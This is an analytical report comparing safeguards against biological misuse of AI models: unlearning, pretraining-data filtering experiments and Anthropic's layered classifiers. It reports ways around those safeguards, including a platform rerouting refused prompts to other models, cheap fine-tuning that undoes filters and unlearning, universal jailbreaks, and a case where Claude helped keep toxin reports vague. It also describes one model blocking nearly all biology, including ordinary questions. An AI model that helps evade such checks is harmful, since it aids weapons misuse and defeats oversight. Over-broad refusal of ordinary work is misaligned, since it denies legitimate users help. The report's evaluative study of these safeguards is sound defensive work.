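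- A platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more dangerous.
- A researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, in about an hour.
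- A researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimizing them. The stated aim was new medicines, such as painkillers.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and had Claude keep the descriptions in progress reports deliberately vague.

These people were working scientists who could judge Claude's answers for themselves, and several hid their location or identity, so none of them resembles a casual misuser. They mostly wanted Claude to do work such as drafting, planning and data analysis on subjects they already knew.

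Suppression would probably have made no difference to the chikungunya project's access to AI. The platform's developers had already built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse, and they later routed biology prompts to more permissive models before those prompts reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

The bird flu case is more favourable to suppression. Classifiers had blocked the researcher's work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two older, weaker and less protected ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company judged their help mainly clerical. If the company had also made those models unlearn virology, the researcher might have got even less help. However, a virologist can paste in the missing facts and ask only for analysis.

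Suppression might have mattered most in the poxvirus case. The classifiers allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, whereas RMU would have impaired the model's answers on the subject whatever the aim. It would therefore also have failed the applicant's legitimate colleagues, because someone developing a safer vaccine needs the same facts about how the virus disables immune defences as someone who wants to preserve that ability. In the two toxin projects, suppression would affect even more legitimate research, because the forget set would have to cover much of the chemistry behind new painkillers.

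A provider can reduce the harm to legitimate research by giving verified researchers the original model, as Li and colleagues proposed. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from its cases and wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. People who hide behind a reseller would then get the suppressed version, while their colleagues at recognized institutions would get the full one. Students, independent researchers and scientists in excluded countries would be denied the full version along with the misusers.

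These cases can't show how many casual misusers there are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and a person who gets a useless answer and gives up leaves nothing to investigate. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The biology users in Anthropic's cases don't fit that concern well, because they were already skilled.

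In cybercrime, by contrast, a less skilled person can do serious damage without a laboratory. Anthropic reports that several unconnected criminals and a hacktivist with stolen API keys each kept up campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. But unlearning also harms defenders most in this field, and some of Claude's help was ordinary programming and data processing, which no provider would want it to forget.

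### Where a blocked user goes

The internet-only groups in the trials show that a novice who uses a search engine instead of a model has little or no measurable loss in performance on the core laboratory tasks. On computer-based problems, accuracy falls to about a quarter. Search is therefore a good substitute for a model's help with laboratory work, but a poor one for its help with analysis and design.

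Another model is a better substitute. Besides the chikungunya platform, Anthropic describes a China-based developer of targeting software who used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. An open-weight model is the obvious choice for people who want to avoid all supervision. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts such models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. If that still holds in December 2026, the best open models match closed ones released between about December 2025 and June 2026 and would already be better than the models in the Boston trial.

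That is an estimate of general ability, and the gap in dangerous biology could be wider or narrower. Developers of open models can also try to withhold dangerous knowledge, but users can undo the safeguards, just as a thief could with a closed model's weights. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of modified versions with disabled safeguards already exist, so a casual misuser doesn't have to modify a model.

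Copying may also be narrowing the gap. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a campaign by Alibaba to train its Qwen models. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on Claude's answers could gain dangerous abilities in biology even when few of those answers were about biology, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, but if it is right, suppression protects less against distillation than the missing virology answers would suggest.

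The coding ability of closed models can make substitutes easier to use. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude's coding tool to retrain Evo 2, an open model of genetic sequences. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans and similar organisms out of its training data. Lukosiute partly undid that precaution in one weekend for about $760, and Claude never refused. The improvement on viruses outside the new training data was not statistically significant, and Righetti and colleagues consider the risk low because other public models already do better. Still, unlearning virology in Claude would probably not have removed most of the programming skill this work required.

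The amount of harm that suppression prevents therefore depends on how often blocked people give up, or try a substitute that isn't good enough and fail. These outcomes are most plausible for abilities that only the newest closed models have, and for people who lack the training to fill the gaps. They also require the other leading providers to restrict the same knowledge, because opening an account with a competitor takes a few minutes.

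If the person waits for an open model to catch up, suppression delays the harm by perhaps 6 to 12 months. The delay can prevent the harm entirely if the person loses interest or is arrested, or if better defences arrive in time. Righetti and colleagues recommend one such defence, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would work whichever model an attacker had used. Each new generation of closed models starts another delay, so a provider that keeps suppressing knowledge can hold casual misusers some months behind the frontier indefinitely, but it can't stop the abilities available to them from growing.

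If an adequate substitute already exists, a person can use it to do the same harm, so suppression doesn't prevent it. Suppression may make things slightly worse, because the provider can no longer see what the person is doing. The provider uncovered the chikungunya project only because the request had reached Claude.

AI models may not yet give novices in biology much help in causing harm. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial, run before Beam's release, in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers wanted to know whether Beam would add to the risk, and they concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The sample was too small to establish that, and five hours is a short time. But comparing a model with its rivals is the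 right test for suppression too. Before a provider accepts the damage that suppression does to legitimate virology, it should find out how much worse off a blocked user would be with the best model that anyone can download.

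## Training experiments on filtering the pretraining data

A perfect pretraining filter would leave no dangerous knowledge in the weights for a jailbreak, a fine-tuning customer or a thief to recover. Real filters miss some dangerous texts and remove some useful ones. The surest way to measure a filter's effect is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the original. A few teams have done this since 2025, mostly with small models.

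### How a filter works

A pretraining dataset can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts or a large language model to read. Developers therefore check most of them very cheaply and save the careful reading for the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe such a filter in unusual detail. The team came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and it built the filter in four steps:

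1. Make a word list. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set.
2. Search every document for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data. This simple text search settled about 92% of documents.
3. Pass the rest to a classifier. The team trained a small language model on 198,184 examples to tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology and other text. It scores each document, and the filter drops those above a chosen threshold.
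4. Replace what the filter dropped. In one version, the team filled the gap with documents that contained the listed terms but had passed the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text about the same.

The classifier used about 0.8% as much computation as training the model. The percentage would be smaller for a larger model, because the computation the classifier needs per document doesn't depend on the model's size.

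### Models that never read the texts

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For another, they used only the word list and removed every document containing two or more of its terms. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialized text. For a third, they kept documents flagged by the word list in the final phase if the classifier labeled them harmless. It labeled nearly half of them harmless, which lowered the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

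O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP biology. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. A model without virology knowledge but otherwise intact might therefore score well above chance on the original test, so earlier unlearning results near 25% suggest disruption more than missing knowledge.

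With the options hidden, the filtered models scored at about chance, and their abilities outside biology did not measurably decline. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a suppression method related to RMU, and Che and colleagues tested it under the name representation rerouting. It trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. The table compares the two approaches' results.

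| Test on hazardous biology | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, options shown | Some protection | Better |
| Plain questions, options hidden | Slightly better | Good protection |
| 16 solved questions placed before the question | Some protection | Better |
| Automated prompt search | Better on average | Some protection |
| Passage with the answer placed in the prompt | No protection | Good protection |
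| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | No loss of protection | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers | Resists up to about 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

If a closed model has no fine-tuning service, its customers can attempt only what the first five rows describe. In those rows, suppression did about as well as filtering overall, and clearly better when the prompt contained the answer.

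For that test, the team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude write a question about each one, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, since they had lost facts but could still use information in the prompt. The models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. This supports the earlier conjecture that methods like RMU also disrupt a model's use of text that a user pastes in, although the evidence comes from a different method and from small models without chat training.

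O'Brien and colleagues put the filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning at more than ten times that of earlier methods. The attack consisted of two passes over the whole forget set, 305 million tokens in all. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle and point to what WMDP cost to make. That cost probably overstates the obstacle, because it also covers thousands of exam questions that an attacker doesn't need.

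Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model protected against solved examples better than either method alone, and it closed much of the gap when the prompt supplied the answer. Suppression can therefore add protection even to a model that never learned the subject. The team also tried to add protection by training filtered models on deliberately false biology. This failed and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because any text that sounded like biology helped them guess.

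Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. When two other teams removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data, some jailbreaks worked better on their models than on unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no particular facts to be abusive, but needs details found in few documents to explain a laboratory procedure. A provider that worries mainly about harassment should therefore expect little benefit from filtering.

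### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of recognizing texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and ask it to judge each document, but the company could not afford to do this for the whole dataset. The team instead used a much smaller classifier, which did nearly as well on the test documents.

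Chen and colleagues also had the larger model check what the smaller one had flagged. Filtering then stopped working, and the harmful score rose slightly. They suggest that their test documents, which language models had written, did not resemble real pretraining data. A classifier can therefore do well in testing and still make a poor filter, and developers may find out only after training a model.

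The best filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance score. By the earlier formula, Anthropic's unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered one could answer about 8%. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, it removed about 84% of that model's above-chance score in biology.

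*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* called these results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. Both show that filtering can lower scores on tests of harmful knowledge without reducing general ability. But the *Deep Ignorance* filters brought scores on one version of the test down to chance, while Anthropic's left most of the margin above chance. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic removed less text, though it did not publish the share. Its unfiltered model also contained so little of the tested knowledge that the experiment is weak evidence about models that contain a lot. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

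### Filtering word by word

Dropping whole documents is crude because a useful page may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a developer must either keep the paragraph or lose the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They could not train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to prevent their models from learning medicine while preserving biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

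Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With placeholders, the largest model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored near chance on medical licensing questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

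The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little the model learned, not how much work an attacker would need to teach it. Rathi and Radford measured that work separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. The model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model unlearned with RMU, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

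That last figure is much less favourable to ordinary filtering than the result in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered documents. The two teams measured different things, and predicting medical prose is easier to relearn than answering difficult virology questions. They also compared filtering with different suppression methods. Still, the figure suggests that the large advantage of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to every subject or filter.

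A filtered model can also be hard to control. When asked about medicine, some filtered models gave fluent but false answers, such as naming cancer as a possible cause of dry lips. A provider would want the model to decline instead. Rathi and Radford found that the model trained with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. After refusal training, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

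Token filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of them, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text.

### Protein models and the cost of undoing a filter

Some AI models learn from protein sequences rather than text, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on data that either included or excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and hardly affected other tasks. As with text, the effect was greater in larger models.

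The team also compared narrow and broad filters. The narrowest removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data. In a model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed about 42 times as much data as the narrowest but damaged viral predictions only 1.6 times as much. So a narrow filter achieved most of the effect, though much of the damage was to predictions about one family, the retroviruses.

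Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Most of the sequences are public, so finding them would not have been an obstacle. The result agrees with the weekend experiment in which Lukosiute partly undid the filtering of Evo 2.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost under $100 if the attacker already has the texts. A single fine-tuning run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $50. At the same price per step, the 16 steps that Che and colleagues needed to reverse unlearning would cost about eight cents. By this rough comparison, filtering is hundreds of times more expensive to undo than unlearning, but $50 is still not much of a barrier.

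### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that a model with no dangerous knowledge would be safe against both jailbreaks and theft, which is hard to achieve any other way. But Anthropic's narrow filters, which removed only text directly about such weapons, had fairly small effects on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could improve them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

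Wei also expected filtering pretraining data to matter less as models did more of their own research with search tools. Anthropic had tried filtering what the tools returned, but this didn't provide enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen conversations, because it can update them when new jailbreaks appear. Wei left open the possibility that filtering pretraining data might suit subjects with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

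A researcher who had worked on *Deep Ignorance* replied that this was useful to know but too vague to settle the matter. Wei had not said how much related knowledge the models lost with each filter, how carefully Anthropic had built the filters, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real tasks. It was also unclear whether the company had replaced the text it removed. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, adding general biology text had made up for most of the loss in harmless knowledge, and the models' scores on ordinary biology tests had not fallen notably.

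Others noted that Wei's claims about tools and the need for broad filters were partly predictions. One suggested that more capable models might infer the missing facts from what they had read, and another objected that nobody had shown this. The published evidence on model size favours filtering so far, because Rathi and Radford and the protein team both found larger effects in larger models. But their largest models had 1.8 and 3 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn from a few texts that slip through the filter.

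The two sides also measured success differently. *Deep Ignorance* measured recall of facts, and a filter that removes the facts does well on such a test. According to one participant in the discussion, Anthropic wanted its models, even with web search, to stay below AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the point at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 confirms that the company gives its models search tools in tests of dangerous knowledge. Filtering the pretraining data can do little about facts that the model looks up during the test, so Anthropic's disappointment and O'Brien's success are compatible.

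The same participant wrote that Anthropic had filtered weapons-related text out of Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below ASL-3, but that the model had not ended up clearly below that level. Anthropic's documents confirm only the outcome. The company reports in the system card that it could not rule out ASL-3 risks. People who planned a biological weapon with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The card mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for the training data, including deduplication and classification, but does not name weapons as a target. Anthropic describes the data for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 in much the same words.

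The table of deployment measures in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes classifiers, monitoring, a bug bounty and access controls, but no pretraining filter. However, O'Brien and colleagues cite the system card among developers' public mentions of filtering harmful content. The claim about Opus 4 is plausible because Anthropic was experimenting with such filters around that time, but these descriptions do not establish it.

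OpenAI has been more explicit about a closed model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying it reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content when it trained an open-weight model. So at least one widely used closed model had such a filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that no frontier developer had said precisely what it removed or how well this had worked, so it is impossible to tell how much misuse these filters prevent.

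### Filtering and suppression behind an API

Filtering's clearest advantage is that it survives fine-tuning. If the provider keeps the weights secure and doesn't sell fine-tuning, customers can only prompt the model, so this advantage doesn't affect what they can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking held up against prompts about as well as filtering. Wei's objection about search tools favours suppression, because a filtered model can use the text it finds, while a model with circuit breaking may fail to make sense of it. Nobody has shown that circuit breaking still has this effect in large models that can reason about a text for hours and rephrase it.

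If the provider does sell fine-tuning, filtering is much more attractive. Harmless training data can undo RMU and circuit breaking, but it did not undo the filtering. A customer who wanted to restore the knowledge would have to upload a large collection of hazardous biology, which a provider can spot much more easily than ten harmless examples, so screening customers' training data becomes practical. A suppression method that survives fine-tuning, as MCU with CIR may do, would remove much of this advantage at a lower cost.

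Filtering still helps after a theft, but less than the phrase "tamper-resistant" suggests. The cost of fine-tuning on a given amount of text grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. If a model 100 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance* needed the same amount of text, restoring its knowledge would cost about $5,000 instead of $50. Larger models may need more text, as the protein models did, but anyone who could steal a leading AI company's weights could probably afford several times that. The filter would mainly protect against thieves who lack the right texts or don't bother to look for them.

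Finding out whether a filter works costs a developer more than the computing time needed to run it. A team can run RMU in a few hundred updates, check the damage and try other settings the same day, but to compare two filters it has to pretrain two models. One participant in the discussion of Wei's statement estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, which a large company can easily afford many times over. But results from such small models may not predict what a filter will do to a much larger one, and the company will not want to repeat its largest training run to check. It also has to choose the filter before it knows what the finished model can do, and if it notices another hazard later, it would have to train the model again to filter that out.

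Filtering has the better record on precision. RMU seriously damaged performance in neighbouring subjects, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general abilities and token filtering only slightly reduced performance in biology. But these are mostly tests at the level of school and university courses, which can't measure what a working virologist would lose. That loss was Wei's concern, and suppression causes it too.

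Li and colleagues proposed that providers who use unlearning offer a separate version to verified experts, which would also work with filtering. But a provider that filtered would not already have the expert version and would have to make it by training a copy of the model further on the texts it had left out. Rathi and Radford think a developer could do this fairly efficiently without retraining from scratch. The researcher who answered Wei proposed the same arrangement and guessed that more than 99% of users would never need the expert version.

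Either way, a thief could take the expert version. To avoid this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider train only the filtered model and keep the sensitive texts in a separate database, which the model may search when it works for a trusted user. It then becomes useful that filtering doesn't stop the model from using facts supplied in the prompt, and someone who stole the weights would not get the database with them. If suppression stopped the model from understanding the texts, the provider would have to leave suppression out of the version that trusted users get.

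A provider with a finished model and no fine-tuning service has little reason to pay for a new pretraining run to replace suppression with filtering. For its next model, it can filter the pretraining data narrowly at small extra cost and still add suppression to the public version, because the two protect against different attacks. A broad filter is harder to justify while the weights stay private, because scientists would lose the knowledge whether or not anyone stole the weights.

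## Output classifiers on deployed models

Anthropic preferred classifiers to pretraining filters and has published detailed tests of its classifiers on its commercial models. No provider appears to have published comparable tests of unlearning. If a provider already runs good classifiers, suppression is worth only the extra protection it provides.

Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly.

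In the first version, from 2025, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read Claude's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38%. In a contest to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a field. The main weakness was that the second classifier checked answers without the prompts, so an answer in a code the user had set up with the model could look harmless.

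### How the January 2026 system works

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement that judges the answer together with the prompt. (Wei is the Jerry Wei who explained Anthropic's doubts about filtering.) The system works while Claude is still writing:

1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations at every layer and turns them into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. It does this for all traffic.
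2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so a single odd word doesn't set it off.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a stronger classifier reads the whole exchange. About 5.5% of traffic gets this second check. The classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with extra training for the job.
4. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

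The combined score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The two scores count almost equally, so either can outweigh the other. If the system blocked everything above 0, an exchange that scored 2 on the probe and −3 on the stronger classifier would get a combined score of −0.25 and go through.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that Claude has to produce anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

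Training the probe takes some care. The labels in the training data show only whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to judge the exchange as it unfolds. A conversation that ends in instructions for a weapon may begin with small talk, and an ordinary training loss would penalize the probe for scoring the small talk as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's share of the loss by

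$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$ and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The probe then learns mostly from the tokens it already finds most suspicious. In a harmless conversation, those tokens are its worst mistakes, so the same weighting also discourages false alarms.

### What the tests found

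Anthropic invited red-teamers (who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares the previous design with three newer ones.

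| System | Computing overhead relative to the previous system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (January 2026) | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

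Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the January system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got all eight questions answered, even at half the detail, so this vulnerability must have worked on six or seven.

One vulnerability is too few to show how much harder the new system is to break. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the chance of finding one or none at that rate is

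$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12.$$

The new system might be no more robust than the old one, although it takes much less compute to run. The two systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds of testing.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the 87% drop that Anthropic reports from the 2025 version's 0.38% probably came from something other than the new design, because the previous system refused only 0.073% of queries in the newer comparison.

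Outside testers have also found that classifiers and other safeguards can be broken but are improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. However, the time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A determined attacker can easily put in several hours of expert work, though a casual misuser will not.

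Evading classifiers used to make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two older attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports later attacks that got past the classifiers on deployed Claude models with little loss of ability.

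By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes an essay in which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A provider in this position has a strong commercial reason to want another safeguard, because it could release the model sooner if suppression stopped enough of the misuse that the classifiers missed.

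### How classifiers compare with suppression

When a model is behind an API, we can fairly judge both suppression and output classifiers by what users can get out of it. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay want to judge all unlearning this way, with statistical guarantees on a model's outputs (*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, 2026). They would rather have a model that learned someone's private data but is certified not to reveal it than one that never saw the data but might reveal it anyway. By that standard, leaving knowledge in the weights is not a defect in itself, and suppression and classifiers are two ways to keep users from getting that knowledge.

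| | Classifiers | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a new bypass | Train a new classifier and leave the model alone | Change the model's weights and test the whole model again |
| False alarms | Some harmless requests refused or sent to another model | Worse answers across a subject, without explanation |
| Records of attempts | The provider can log every block | None, unless something else recognizes the request |
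| Exceptions for vetted users | Looser rules on their accounts | A second set of weights |
| Cost per query | About 1% more computing on Claude Opus 4 | None |
| Protection after a theft | None, because the classifiers stay on the provider's servers | Little, because brief fine-tuning reverses it |

Suppression's lower computing needs were a real advantage when classifiers added 23.7% to computing, but few providers would choose between the two on that basis when classifiers add only 1%. Neither safeguard is of much use unless the weights stay private.

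#### Speed of update

Anthropic had to update a classifier quickly in June 2026. Three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, trained within about two weeks, that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The bypass seems to have been minor, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

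A provider could rerun RMU at least as fast as it could replace a classifier, because RMU needs only a few hundred updates. But the provider would then have to test far more, because new weights can change any answer, while a new classifier can only wrongly block or allow an exchange. Unlearning has sometimes weakened a model's refusals on unrelated subjects.

#### False alarms

The 0.05% refusal rate is a poor guide to what users of the strongest models experience. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it thought the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke, and that one observer complained the model wouldn't explain how babies are made. At launch, the safeguards for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity together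 activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the biology rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that blocked biology requests fell by about 85% as a result. Most of the improvement was in health and education. Fable 5 still would not do virology, toxicology or molecular design, so the company acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

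A classifier this broad withholds a whole subject, much as RMU does, but it is better for honest users. When it blocks a biology request in Anthropic's apps, the system normally passes the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and notifies the user. A student who asks a question about viruses and is blocked will therefore usually still get a competent answer, whereas RMU would give them a poor answer and no explanation. A provider using an unlearned model could also send such questions to another model, but it would need a classifier to recognize them.

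A provider can also limit a classifier's false alarms in advance. Conformal prediction, the statistical method that Alkhatib and colleagues use as their main example, offers one way to do it. The provider scores $n$ harmless exchanges and sets the threshold at the

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th}$$

smallest score. A new harmless exchange then exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$, provided it comes from the same source as the sample. With 9,999 exchanges and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the 9,990th smallest score.

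The same calculation can't guarantee how many dangerous exchanges get through, because attackers look for requests unlike anything in the sample, while honest users mostly keep asking the kinds of question in it. Suppression has the same problem, so a low average rate of harmful answers after unlearning doesn't guarantee a low rate for an attacker who keeps searching.

#### Records of attempts

When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can see who sent it and look into what else that account has been doing. Suppression alone doesn't alert the provider, because its systems treat a useless answer to a dangerous question like any other answer. The provider could search its logs for such questions later, but it would still need some kind of classifier to find them.

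Records also help the provider improve its safeguards. Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all Fable 5 traffic. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, the company says it uses the data to refine its classifiers but not to train models.

Anthropic charges customers for certain refusals, including those in biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A single refusal costs very little, but an attacker who sends thousands of variations pays for each failure and gives the provider thousands of chances to notice the attack.

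The records will have gaps, however, because some business customers do not want Anthropic to hold their data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system, due to start in the autumn of 2026, that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model without any data retention. Classifiers can still block requests from these customers, but Anthropic has less to investigate afterwards. Suppression is unaffected because it does not depend on records.

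### A full model for vetted users

Large providers now give vetted users fuller access than the public gets, as Li and colleagues proposed, but Anthropic does this with classifiers rather than unlearning. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organizations. Anthropic has continued the arrangement for a newer model (*Claude Mythos 5.2*).

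OpenAI has similar programmes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and admission depends partly on their biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some legitimate researchers. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers OpenAI's mainline models, and organizations that need its most capable biology models apply separately.

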